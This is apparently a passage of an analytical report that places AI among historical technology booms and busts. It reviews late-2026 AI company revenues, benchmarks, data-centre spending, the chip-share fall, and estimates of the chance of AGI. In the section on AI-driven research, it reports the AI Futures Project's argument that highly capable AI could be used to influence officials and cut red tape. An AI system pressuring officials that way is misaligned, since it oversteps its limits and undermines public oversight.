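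A supporter of flight in 1900 who was waiting only for better engines would have been watching the wrong input. The Wrights flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower, while the engine in Langley's failed aircraft weighed nearly the same and produced about 52. The Wrights had worked out how a pilot could keep a machine balanced in the air, and had practised on gliders for years before adding an engine.

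Finding the missing input is sometimes not enough. Passenger airships seemed to lack helium, but the US Navy had it and its helium airships *Akron* and *Macon* still went down in storms, in 1933 and 1935. Electric cars and aeroplanes are famous examples because they eventually succeeded, so they show only that success can follow repeated failures.

For neural networks the missing inputs were probably computing power and large collections of examples. Researchers had published the main training method by 1986. A 1998 network that read handwritten digits had about 60,000 adjustable numbers. AlexNet, which won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, used much the same ideas with about 60 million. Its makers trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics chips designed for video games. Its error rate was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The old method's sudden success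 at a larger scale is strong evidence that scale had been the obstacle.

A shortage of computing power explains the neglect of neural networks in the 1990s well but the failure of expert systems poorly, since DEC would still have had to rewrite its rules even with faster computers. That is a reason to treat the two as separate technologies. However, the shortage explains past failures at particular tasks, such as recognising pictures, and promoters now promise much more. Engineers could estimate how much energy a battery had to store for an electric car to replace a petrol one, but nobody knows how much computing power would make a machine as capable as a person, or whether any amount would.

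### When no class seems to fit

Some people conclude that AI is too unusual to fit any reference class. Yudkowsky preferred to drop analogies and reason about causes, accepting that this supports only weak and vague predictions. He expected comparisons with railways or farming to mislead because a system that could improve itself would differ from them in so many ways. Kokotajlo mentions a related doubt about whether to think of AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species, and Gartner's charts would not be relevant if it is a species.

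Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are essentially unique, and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Both look less unique now. The Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of American reactors in 2000 was about ten times too high, a common kind of error among promoters of new energy sources. Leukaemia turned out to be several diseases that needed separate treatments. A drug approved in 2001 made one form manageable for most patients, but other forms still kill many. Kahneman and Tversky also suggested finding a comparison class by changing the question. The cost of developing a new product may have no precedent, but there are plenty of precedents for the percentage by which such projects exceed their budgets. Likewise, AI's effect on the economy may be hard to compare with anything, but we can look at how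 far promoters' predicted dates for past technologies were from the real ones.

The main reply to people who reject every comparison class is that they then depend on unaided judgement, which has a bad record. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the answer fell outside them more than 25% of the time. A strong feeling that a case is unique is also poor evidence, because knowing any project well produces that feeling, as it presumably did for the curriculum team in Israel.

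The reply goes slightly too far, because forecasters can also use measurements and calculations instead of classes or hunches. Coffman and Odlyzko forecast internet traffic well from measured growth, and engineers could work out from drag alone that Concorde would burn too much fuel. Arguments like these deserve weight when they include dates and figures that others can check. Without those, it is better to start from a rough class that includes the failures than from confidence that a case is special, even if the evidence about AI later moves the estimate a long way.

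## Placing AI among the cases in late 2026

In December 2026, AI companies' share prices are falling while their sales grow, as happened with British railways in 1847 and the internet in 2001. Those two technologies showed five signs during their busts that airships and Web3 mostly lacked, and we can now look for the same signs in AI. Many of the figures come from companies that are trying to raise money, or from people close to them, so it matters who produced each one.

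### Paying use

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the best-documented sales of any AI company because American law required it to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and, for the second and third quarters, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The first-quarter figure is the first-half figure minus the second-quarter figure.

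| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | not given |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Companies that file this form must have their full-year accounts audited, but not their quarterly ones, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 are probably audited and those for 2026 probably are not.

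Anthropic took in more than three times as much revenue in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, although growing 47% every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of this came from how accounting rules treat convertible debt. Its backers had lent it money that they could convert into shares, and when Anthropic's valuation rose, the increase in the value of that debt counted as a loss. The operating loss, a better measure of the business, was about 3% of revenue in the third quarter.

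More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend roughly $900, even after allowing for those who left. But five customers provide about a quarter of the revenue. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) adds that many customers can leave whenever they like and that Anthropic did not name the five. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those five use the models themselves or resell them.

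OpenAI's revenue figures are unaudited, and the latest come from unnamed people. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The sources mostly blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*), but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had confirmed a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion that same month, also from unnamed sources, who were either wrong or measuring something different.

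Annualised revenue is a projection, not money that a company has received. OpenAI calculates it by adding the yearly value of its current subscriptions to a projection of recent usage. If subscriptions were worth $30 billion a year and customers spent $1.7 billion on usage last month, annualised revenue would be 30 + 12 × 1.7, or about $50 billion. If usage then fell by 10% for one month, annualised revenue would drop by about $2 billion, although OpenAI would have lost only $170 million. OpenAI's actual revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, roughly 50% more than in the second.

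Two companies' sales could grow quickly while most businesses ignored AI. Most American firms still report not using it, but the share that tell the Census Bureau they do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Larger companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion, up from 27% a year earlier, were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. But the share of all companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

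AI therefore passes the test that Web3 failed, since its customers mostly buy it to use, not to resell at a higher price. The unchanged 37% is the best evidence on the other side. It comes from what managers told a consulting firm, and they may find it hard to separate AI's effect on profit from other influences. But if the spending were paying off widely, the share should have risen along with use.

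### Improvement

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In March METR found that its method had overstated recent models' results by up to 20%, which leaves most of the gain.

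METR has since estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks are also well-defined software jobs that a computer can mark, unlike most office work.

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of the trend since 2024, so the index shows no sign of a slowdown before the shares fell.

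Better test scores have raised revenue in some cases but not others. OpenAI's sales surged after the September launch of GPT-6 and stalled after GPT-6.2. Customers may want improvements that these tests barely measure, such as fewer mistakes that someone has to find and correct.

### What companies still have to change

Software is the best place to look for complementary investment, because AI has changed programming sooner and further than most other work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which programmers' coding activity rose by up to 180% after they began using AI. The programmers released only 30% more software, and downloads did not rise to match.

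One explanation is that writing code was never most of the work. Someone also has to decide what to build, test it, fix it and get it to users. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times faster. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of the time it took before, so a team can release 30% more. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 56% more. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, but the calculation shows how a huge gain in one step can become a modest one overall. Factory owners had the same trouble when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the shafts in place.

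A less hopeful explanation is that much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing. The flat downloads fit this better, although they could also be flat because people already have plenty of software. The study can't distinguish a bottleneck from wasted effort, because both would produce more code with few extra releases.

Defenders of AI can point out that companies still need quicker ways to check AI's work, procedures that give agents whole tasks instead of fragments, and records that the software can read. Some companies are clearly investing in these changes. One sign is that more large firms are expanding their use of agents. Another is that the share of Anthropic's larger customers using its finished applications as well as its underlying models rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to more than half by the third quarter of 2026. Neither trend shows that the changes are working, and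 the productivity J-curve can't settle the question, since a wasted investment produces the same early dip as a sound one.

Anthropic should be one of the places where AI helps most. It told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its revenue per employee had risen from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year. The rise in revenue per employee mainly reflects demand for what Anthropic sells, just as an oil company's revenue per employee jumps when the price of oil doubles, even if no one works differently. Gains at companies that only buy AI would be better evidence of how much it helps.

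The cost of checking AI output may matter most in the long run. If staff have to check nearly everything an AI system produces, that cost recurs with every task, much as the upkeep of expert systems did. The evidence so far doesn't show whether they will have to.

### Cheap models and price cuts

Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index in September with 58. The open models are behind, but a business that needs to sort emails or summarise documents may not need the best model.

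Competition has pushed prices down. The investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily wrote on 26 November that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% in July, to match Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, and that AI prices had more than halved since May. Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have cut prices on some models.

For OpenAI's shareholders this looks like the aeroplane overtaking the airship, but for AI as a technology it is nearly the reverse, because a customer who switches from OpenAI to a free Chinese model is still using AI. Price cuts also make sales harder to interpret. If a company halves its prices and its revenue stays the same, its customers are using twice as much. Use of OpenAI's models may therefore have risen during its two months of flat revenue, though it has not cut all its prices by half and nobody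 outside the company can work out total use.

Railways had price wars too. In the 1860s Cornelius Vanderbilt, who ran the New York Central, competed with Jay Gould and Jim Fisk of the Erie railway to carry cattle from Buffalo to New York. Vanderbilt cut his rate from the usual $125 or so a carload to $1. His trains filled up, but he then found that Gould and Fisk had bought thousands of cattle and were shipping them on his line at his expense. Fat Tail Daily uses the story to argue that investors should prefer companies that use AI to those that supply it. The story is an anecdote more than evidence, but shippers did gain more from competition between railways than shareholders did.

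Believers in AI often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as engines used it more efficiently. They expect cheaper AI to increase total spending in the same way. But spending rises only if use grows enough to more than offset the lower price, so when a price halves, customers have to buy more than twice as much. Fat Tail Daily points out that coal demand took years to respond, and lenders may not wait that long.

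Ordinary software and people are the rivals that could stop AI from spreading. Ordinary software is cheaper and more dependable for tasks with fixed rules, such as payroll. For drafting, programming or answering customers' questions, the alternative is usually a person whose time costs more. AI therefore has cheaper rivals in parts of its market, whereas Concorde had one, the 747, across its whole market.

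### Power, memory and reliability

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the biggest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September, nearly the output of one of the new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Developers are looking for ways around the shortage of grid connections. SpaceX reportedly plans to run a data centre in Texas on fuel cells, which make electricity on site (The Business Times, *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies*, 2026).

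Part of the difficulty is political. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and investors expect them to regulate data centres more tightly. In September the Senate defeated a bill to make large data centres pay more towards the electricity infrastructure they need, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. If Congress passes something similar, data centres will cost more and some will open later. But electricity supply can grow and physics doesn't fix its price, so this limit is much less rigid than the weight of air was for airships.

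AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which a few companies make. In December 2025 the American maker Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply more to data centres. Its shares had risen by nearly 244% in 2026 before a fall in the summer, according to Outlook Business' *AI Rally Loses Steam* (2026). New memory factories take years to build, so shortages can hold back data centres until the factories open. Sometimes they open just as demand weakens, which is one reason memory companies' shares rise and fall so sharply.

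Of AI's limits, reliability most directly affects whether companies will give it more work. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To reach 95%, it would need to get 99.95% of the steps right. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better than this. Even so, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

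Mistakes can also hold back developers. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Drag kept Concorde from becoming economical, whereas no known physical law would stop AI from becoming more reliable. But engineers can't calculate how much more computing power or training would make an agent dependable enough to leave alone for a week, so any limit could be far away or very close.

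### Spending, debt and the life of a chip

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have told investors that they will spend more than $760 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fat Tail Daily, and analysts expect the total to pass $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is a little over 2% of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI. That share is larger than the 1.5% Odlyzko estimated for the American telecoms boom, but much smaller than the 7.3% of GDP that British railway companies spent in 1847, at the height of the Railway Mania.

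AI developers have also promised to buy computing power for years ahead. Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. An earlier New York Times tally came to $807 billion over roughly a decade. Muppidi and Hirsch explain that the contracts vary widely. Anthropic can cancel a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Where a contract can't be cancelled, Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the computers.

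A rough calculation shows how much growth these promises require. Spread over ten years, $895 billion is about $90 billion a year. Computing took about 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 55% in the first half. If that share held, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $154 billion a year, 2.3 times its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion by the end of the decade, which over four years is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. Both companies have large reserves. Anthropic had about $132 billion in June and raised another $81 billion when it sold shares. OpenAI said it held more than $130 billion at the end of September, but $130 billion would cover its average bill for only about eight months.

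The companies further down the chain look weakest. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, had bonds yielding almost 18% on 25 November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5%. A business that depends on constant borrowing can't expand for long at 18%. The cost of insuring Oracle's and Alphabet's debts against default also reached a record. Jay Cooke's bank failed in conditions like these in 1873, although Alphabet is far more profitable than any railway that Cooke financed.

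Warren and Gildea offer the best argument against expecting an AI bust. They agree that, as in past busts, investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing else and outsiders are lending much of the money. But most of the builders who went bust had built before they had paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure brings in revenue equal to 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, which would mean those data centres are paying for themselves.

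The estimate depends heavily on how long the chips last. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three would be more realistic. If chips and other short-lived equipment make up 60% of the yearly cost when spread over five years, a three-year life would raise that part by two thirds and the total by 40%. The coverage would then fall from 143% to about 102%. The 60% is an assumption, but any large share for chips would give a similar result.

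Some of the revenue behind the 143% also depends on investors continuing to fund companies that lose money. OpenAI is one of the biggest customers for data centres and loses a lot of money, so investors in effect pay part of its bills. Investors have also worried about "circular financing", in which a supplier such as Nvidia invests in the companies that buy its products. Revenue from a profitable bank or hospital that uses AI is much safer than revenue from an AI company spending its supplier's money.

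Warren and Gildea also estimate that revenue must grow by 64% a year, or 2.7-fold over two years, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to build in that time, though companies can still cancel chips that have not been delivered. Such growth would be extraordinary in most industries, but Anthropic exceeded it within six months. Meeting the target would take much more than Anthropic's growth, however, and OpenAI's recent flat revenue shows how easily the industry could miss it.

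If the builders do go bust, they will leave less behind than the railway or telecoms companies did. Fat Tail Daily predicts that owners would sell spare capacity cheaply and so spread the technology. The buildings and power connections would last for decades, but the chips would be badly out of date after a five-year wait for demand to recover. Cheap surplus chips could help users for a few years after a crash, while the surplus fibre of 2001 was still useful a decade later.

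### What AI shares have done since June

Chip shares peaked first. The Philadelphia index of chip companies reached its record in June, and by July Nvidia was about 11% below its high and the memory maker SK Hynix 24% below. Nvidia recovered to a new record on 6 October, when it was worth $5.78 trillion. The Nasdaq Composite peaked the same day, and the serious fall followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
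|---|---|
| 5 November | Nvidia fell 9% and the chip index about 12% in one day |
| 25 November | The chip index stood more than 43% below its June record. Anthropic traded at $73.85, against a listing price of $83 |
| 1 December | Nvidia was about 34% below its October record. Anthropic had recovered to $110.76 |
| 3 December | Anthropic was 45% above its listing price |
| 4 December | The chip index fell 6.4% after the report on OpenAI's revenue |

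The newsletter of 26 November was therefore right that chip shares were roughly 40% below their peak and that Anthropic had fallen below its listing price, though its remark about Anthropic was out of date within days. On 4 December, Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* reported that CoreWeave fell 12.2% and Oracle 9.5%, while Anthropic rose 4.1%. By then, investors were no longer selling all AI companies together.

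Much of the selling had little to do with whether AI works. CNA's account of 25 November lists the election, proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners, rising inflation and worries about debt. Dell's shares fell 5.7% that day, although the company had raised its sales and profit forecasts for the third time that year. Shares in HPE, a rival server maker, had fallen 16.3% the day before, after it raised its own outlook. But Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, told Reuters that investors feared AI was earning less than they had hoped and that companies would cut their spending as a result.

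Chip shares fell far enough to count as a bust if the threshold is a 20% drop, but not if it is 60%. Their fall was also smaller than the median of 58% in Gildea's construction busts, but he measured falls over three years, and this one is six months old. Even at the low point, the longer boom was largely intact. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) put the chip index at 9,626.80 on 2 December, up from 7,083.13 at the end of 2025. Deutsche Bank's stricter definition of a shakeout also requires companies to leave the industry, and no major AI developer has failed.

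It is fair to call this a financial bust for chip makers and the companies that rent out chips, but too early to call it one for AI companies generally. The recovery in early December is little evidence that the decline is over. The Nasdaq lost more than a third of its value between March and late May 2000, rose by about a third over the summer, and then fell for two more years.

The fall in share prices directly affects only one of the four outcomes, investors' losses. It could also limit how widely AI spreads if it cuts off money for data centres, and there are early signs of that. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The fall is not evidence about whether AI will transform the economy, or about AGI.

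### Goldfarb's score and the people who dispute it

Brent Goldfarb gave AI 8 out of 8 on a scale that reflects his and Kirsch's four conditions for a bubble. Brian Merchant reported the score in *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All* (Wired, 2025).

Goldfarb scored AI in October 2025. One of the conditions, uncertainty about who will profit, has arguably weakened since, because Anthropic has shown that businesses will pay billions of dollars for help with programming. Much uncertainty remains, though, as OpenAI is turning to advertising and cybersecurity for growth, and cheap models may prevent anyone from keeping high profits. Another condition has become stronger, because Anthropic's listing lets the public buy shares in a large company that depends on AI alone. AI would probably still score near the top.

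Several investors disagree that prices are too high. Ross Mayfield, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, said in CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO* that the fundamentals of the AI trade were "still really sound". BlackRock's research arm advised clients to buy more American shares after the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dropped to about 17 times expected earnings, the lowest ratio since 2023. But expected earnings are a forecast, and they would fall if spending on data centres did. Investment firms also benefit when clients keep buying. Russ Mould of the broker AJ Bell was more worried, saying in dpa-AFX's *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* that the market feared spending was out of line with the returns it could generate.

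Both sides could be partly right. Goldfarb's scale concerns the conditions in which investors overpay, while the optimists mostly point to sales. Shareholders can lose heavily while customers keep buying, as happened with the British railways.

### The verdicts

AI is stronger on use by paying customers than any of the technologies that failed. It is weakest on complementary investment, the sign that best separated the earlier successes from the failures. These verdicts are provisional because AI's position could change as quickly as that of self-driving cars did after 2022.

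The verdicts below are judgements about whether AI will come into wide and lasting use. The last column gives dates and thresholds to make them easier to prove wrong.

| Sign | Evidence in late 2026 | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying use | Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion within the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat for two months. 22% of American firms use AI | Like the recovered technologies | Revenue at both companies falling for two quarters without large price cuts, or the share of firms stuck near 22% until the end of 2027 |
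| Improvement | Epoch's index is on trend. METR's tasks are too short to measure the best models | Like the recovered technologies, but weak evidence | A year with almost no gain on Epoch's index, or several new models in a row that bring in no extra spending |
| Complementary investment | Large firms are expanding their use of agents. Coding activity rose far more than releases, and the share of firms reporting a profit effect stayed at 37% | Unclear | Towards recovery if that share passes 50% by 2028. Towards failure if companies that have used agents for three years still report no gain |
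| No cheaper substitute | Open models undercut AI companies but are also AI. People and ordinary software remain the main rivals | Like the recovered technologies | Companies returning work to people or ordinary software because checking AI costs too much |
| No fixed limit near | Power and memory are scarce, but supply can grow. Agents still need frequent human help on long tasks | Unclear | Towards recovery if agents finish day-long tasks 95% of the time without help. Towards failure if error rates stop falling for two years despite heavy spending |

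## Extending the result to AGI and risk claims

The five signs bear on whether people will keep paying for AI. Even if AI matched the recovered technologies on all five, that would suggest only that it will be widely used and may transform the economy. If AI follows the same path as the railways, most offices will rely on it by the 2040s and statisticians will be able to measure its effect on output. But railways never took over most intellectual work or endangered a whole society, so optimists who infer from the railways' recovery that AGI is coming are predicting a different kind of outcome from the one the railways had.

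Sceptics make the matching mistake when they treat a crash in AI shares as proof that AGI or catastrophe won't happen. Share prices can fall because of price cuts or rising interest rates, which are not technical obstacles to AGI. If one company went bankrupt, another could buy its computers and use them to reach AGI. A system could also be dangerous without being profitable. A bust could still delay AGI by cutting spending on computing power.

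### What seventy years without AGI implies

A missed forecast date is mainly evidence about the forecaster. Earlier promoters' broken promises of flying machines did not make the Wright brothers' flight less likely. The better evidence about AGI is that people have been trying to build it since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 without success.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for records like this. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days and wants to estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Using the fraction of past successes as an estimate would give 100% even after three days. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before taking the fraction, which gives (N + 1)/(N + 2).

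For AGI the record is 70 years with no success. Adding the two imaginary years gives one success in 72, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 72, or about 1.4%. The chance of another ten years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the same calculation with data to 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but explained why the result is unreliable. The rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, so someone who applied it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI by 1966 at 91%.

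Davidson kept the method but started from a much lower first-year chance. If that chance is 1 in X, after n years of failure the chance for the next year is 1 in (X + n). Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. To choose X, Davidson considered how often people succeed with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and how often a development transforms work and society. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The table extends his formula to the end of 2026.

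| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance for 2027 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 4% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 1% | 1% |

The last column is lower mainly because fewer years remain. In the third row, seventy years of failure cut the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised to wait 70 years. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts that chance below about 5% must have believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The record doesn't support a high chance either.

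Davidson treats 1956 as a "first trial" with a definite chance of success, which is odd because nobody that year was close enough to AGI to reach it by luck. He replies that the trials are only a convenient way to assign probabilities to the different amounts of effort AGI might need. He accepts that the result depends on inputs that reasonable people will choose differently.

Years are also a poor measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power used to build the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials would occur by 2036. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researcher-years, and 15% when he counted computing power. Combining the three, with some weight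 on AGI being impossible, gave 8%, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

Both inputs have kept growing since 2020. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute, the computing power used to train leading models, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Data on training compute after 2024 are scarce, but if it kept growing at that rate, it doubled about 13 times in the six years after Davidson's data ended. Davidson had already assumed rapid growth, so this is no reason to raise his estimate, and each doubling that passed without AGI should lower it slightly. If a bust cut the growth to one doubling a year, the yearly chance of AGI on this measure would fall by about half.

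Davidson deliberately left AI systems' capabilities out of his model, so its output is only a starting point. Suppose someone judges that systems as capable as today's are four times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is not. That would raise an 8% chance of AGI within ten years to about 26%. The factor of four is invented, and most of the disagreement about AGI is over what it should be.

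### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says they place AI alongside electricity, the car and the internet. They don't think its effects will be small. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, they object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as something like a separate species.

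AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the transcript of a talk that Narayanan gave in July, sets out four stages between a laboratory result and an economic effect:

1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn what the products are good for.
4. Organisations change their jobs, rules and structure around them.

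Narayanan expects the fourth stage to take decades, as it did when factories switched to electricity, and says it has barely begun even in software. His team also studied why users hesitate. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company can use the first kind of agent by giving it only the tasks it can do.

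He treats self-improvement in the laboratory, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which automatically leads to the others. A brilliant drug designed by AI would still have to go through clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also expects AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making software run faster, and more slowly at creative work that nobody knows how to score.

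### The argument from AI-driven research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the comparison with electricity will stop holding within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI companies will use AI to do research that produces better AI, with each round going faster than the last. Slow adoption elsewhere would not interrupt this, since AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Once their systems were far more capable than people, the companies could use them to overcome outside obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that self-improvement had started across the industry.

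Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so AI that helps improve AI would not be unusual for that reason alone. The comparison with earlier technologies fails only if this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people or machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue on AI as Normal Technology, the site named after their essay, that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better design can't remove them. The AI Futures Project replies that adoption often bypasses institutions. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But that figure gives little indication of how much those doctors rely on it. The original essay cited a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August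 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on the economy, where clinical trials and company reorganisations take years. Their case is weaker on catastrophic risk, because a system could do great harm from inside one laboratory or government department without most businesses ever adopting it.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. Their test multiplies three numbers:

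1. How much extra research effort improves algorithms, the methods that determine how much ability a model gains from a given amount of computing. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has roughly tripled, so they put this number at 1.
2. How much better algorithms raise a model's ability. They put this at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index.
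3. How much one more point on the index adds to research effort.

The feedback sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the third number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Nobody has measured that number properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

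At 9% the product is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback of that strength speeds up progress but dies away without new people and computers.

The 9% is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overstate how much a tool helps them, and research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster programmers don't supply. But the figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year once every part of building a model is included. If research effort still only tripled, the first number would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. Effort has probably grown faster than that lately,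 which would push the threshold back up. The data are poor, but the best reading of them is that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become superb at making training more efficient, where a computer can check the results, without getting much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Shortages of electricity or money could also limit an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

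### Warnings and sales promises

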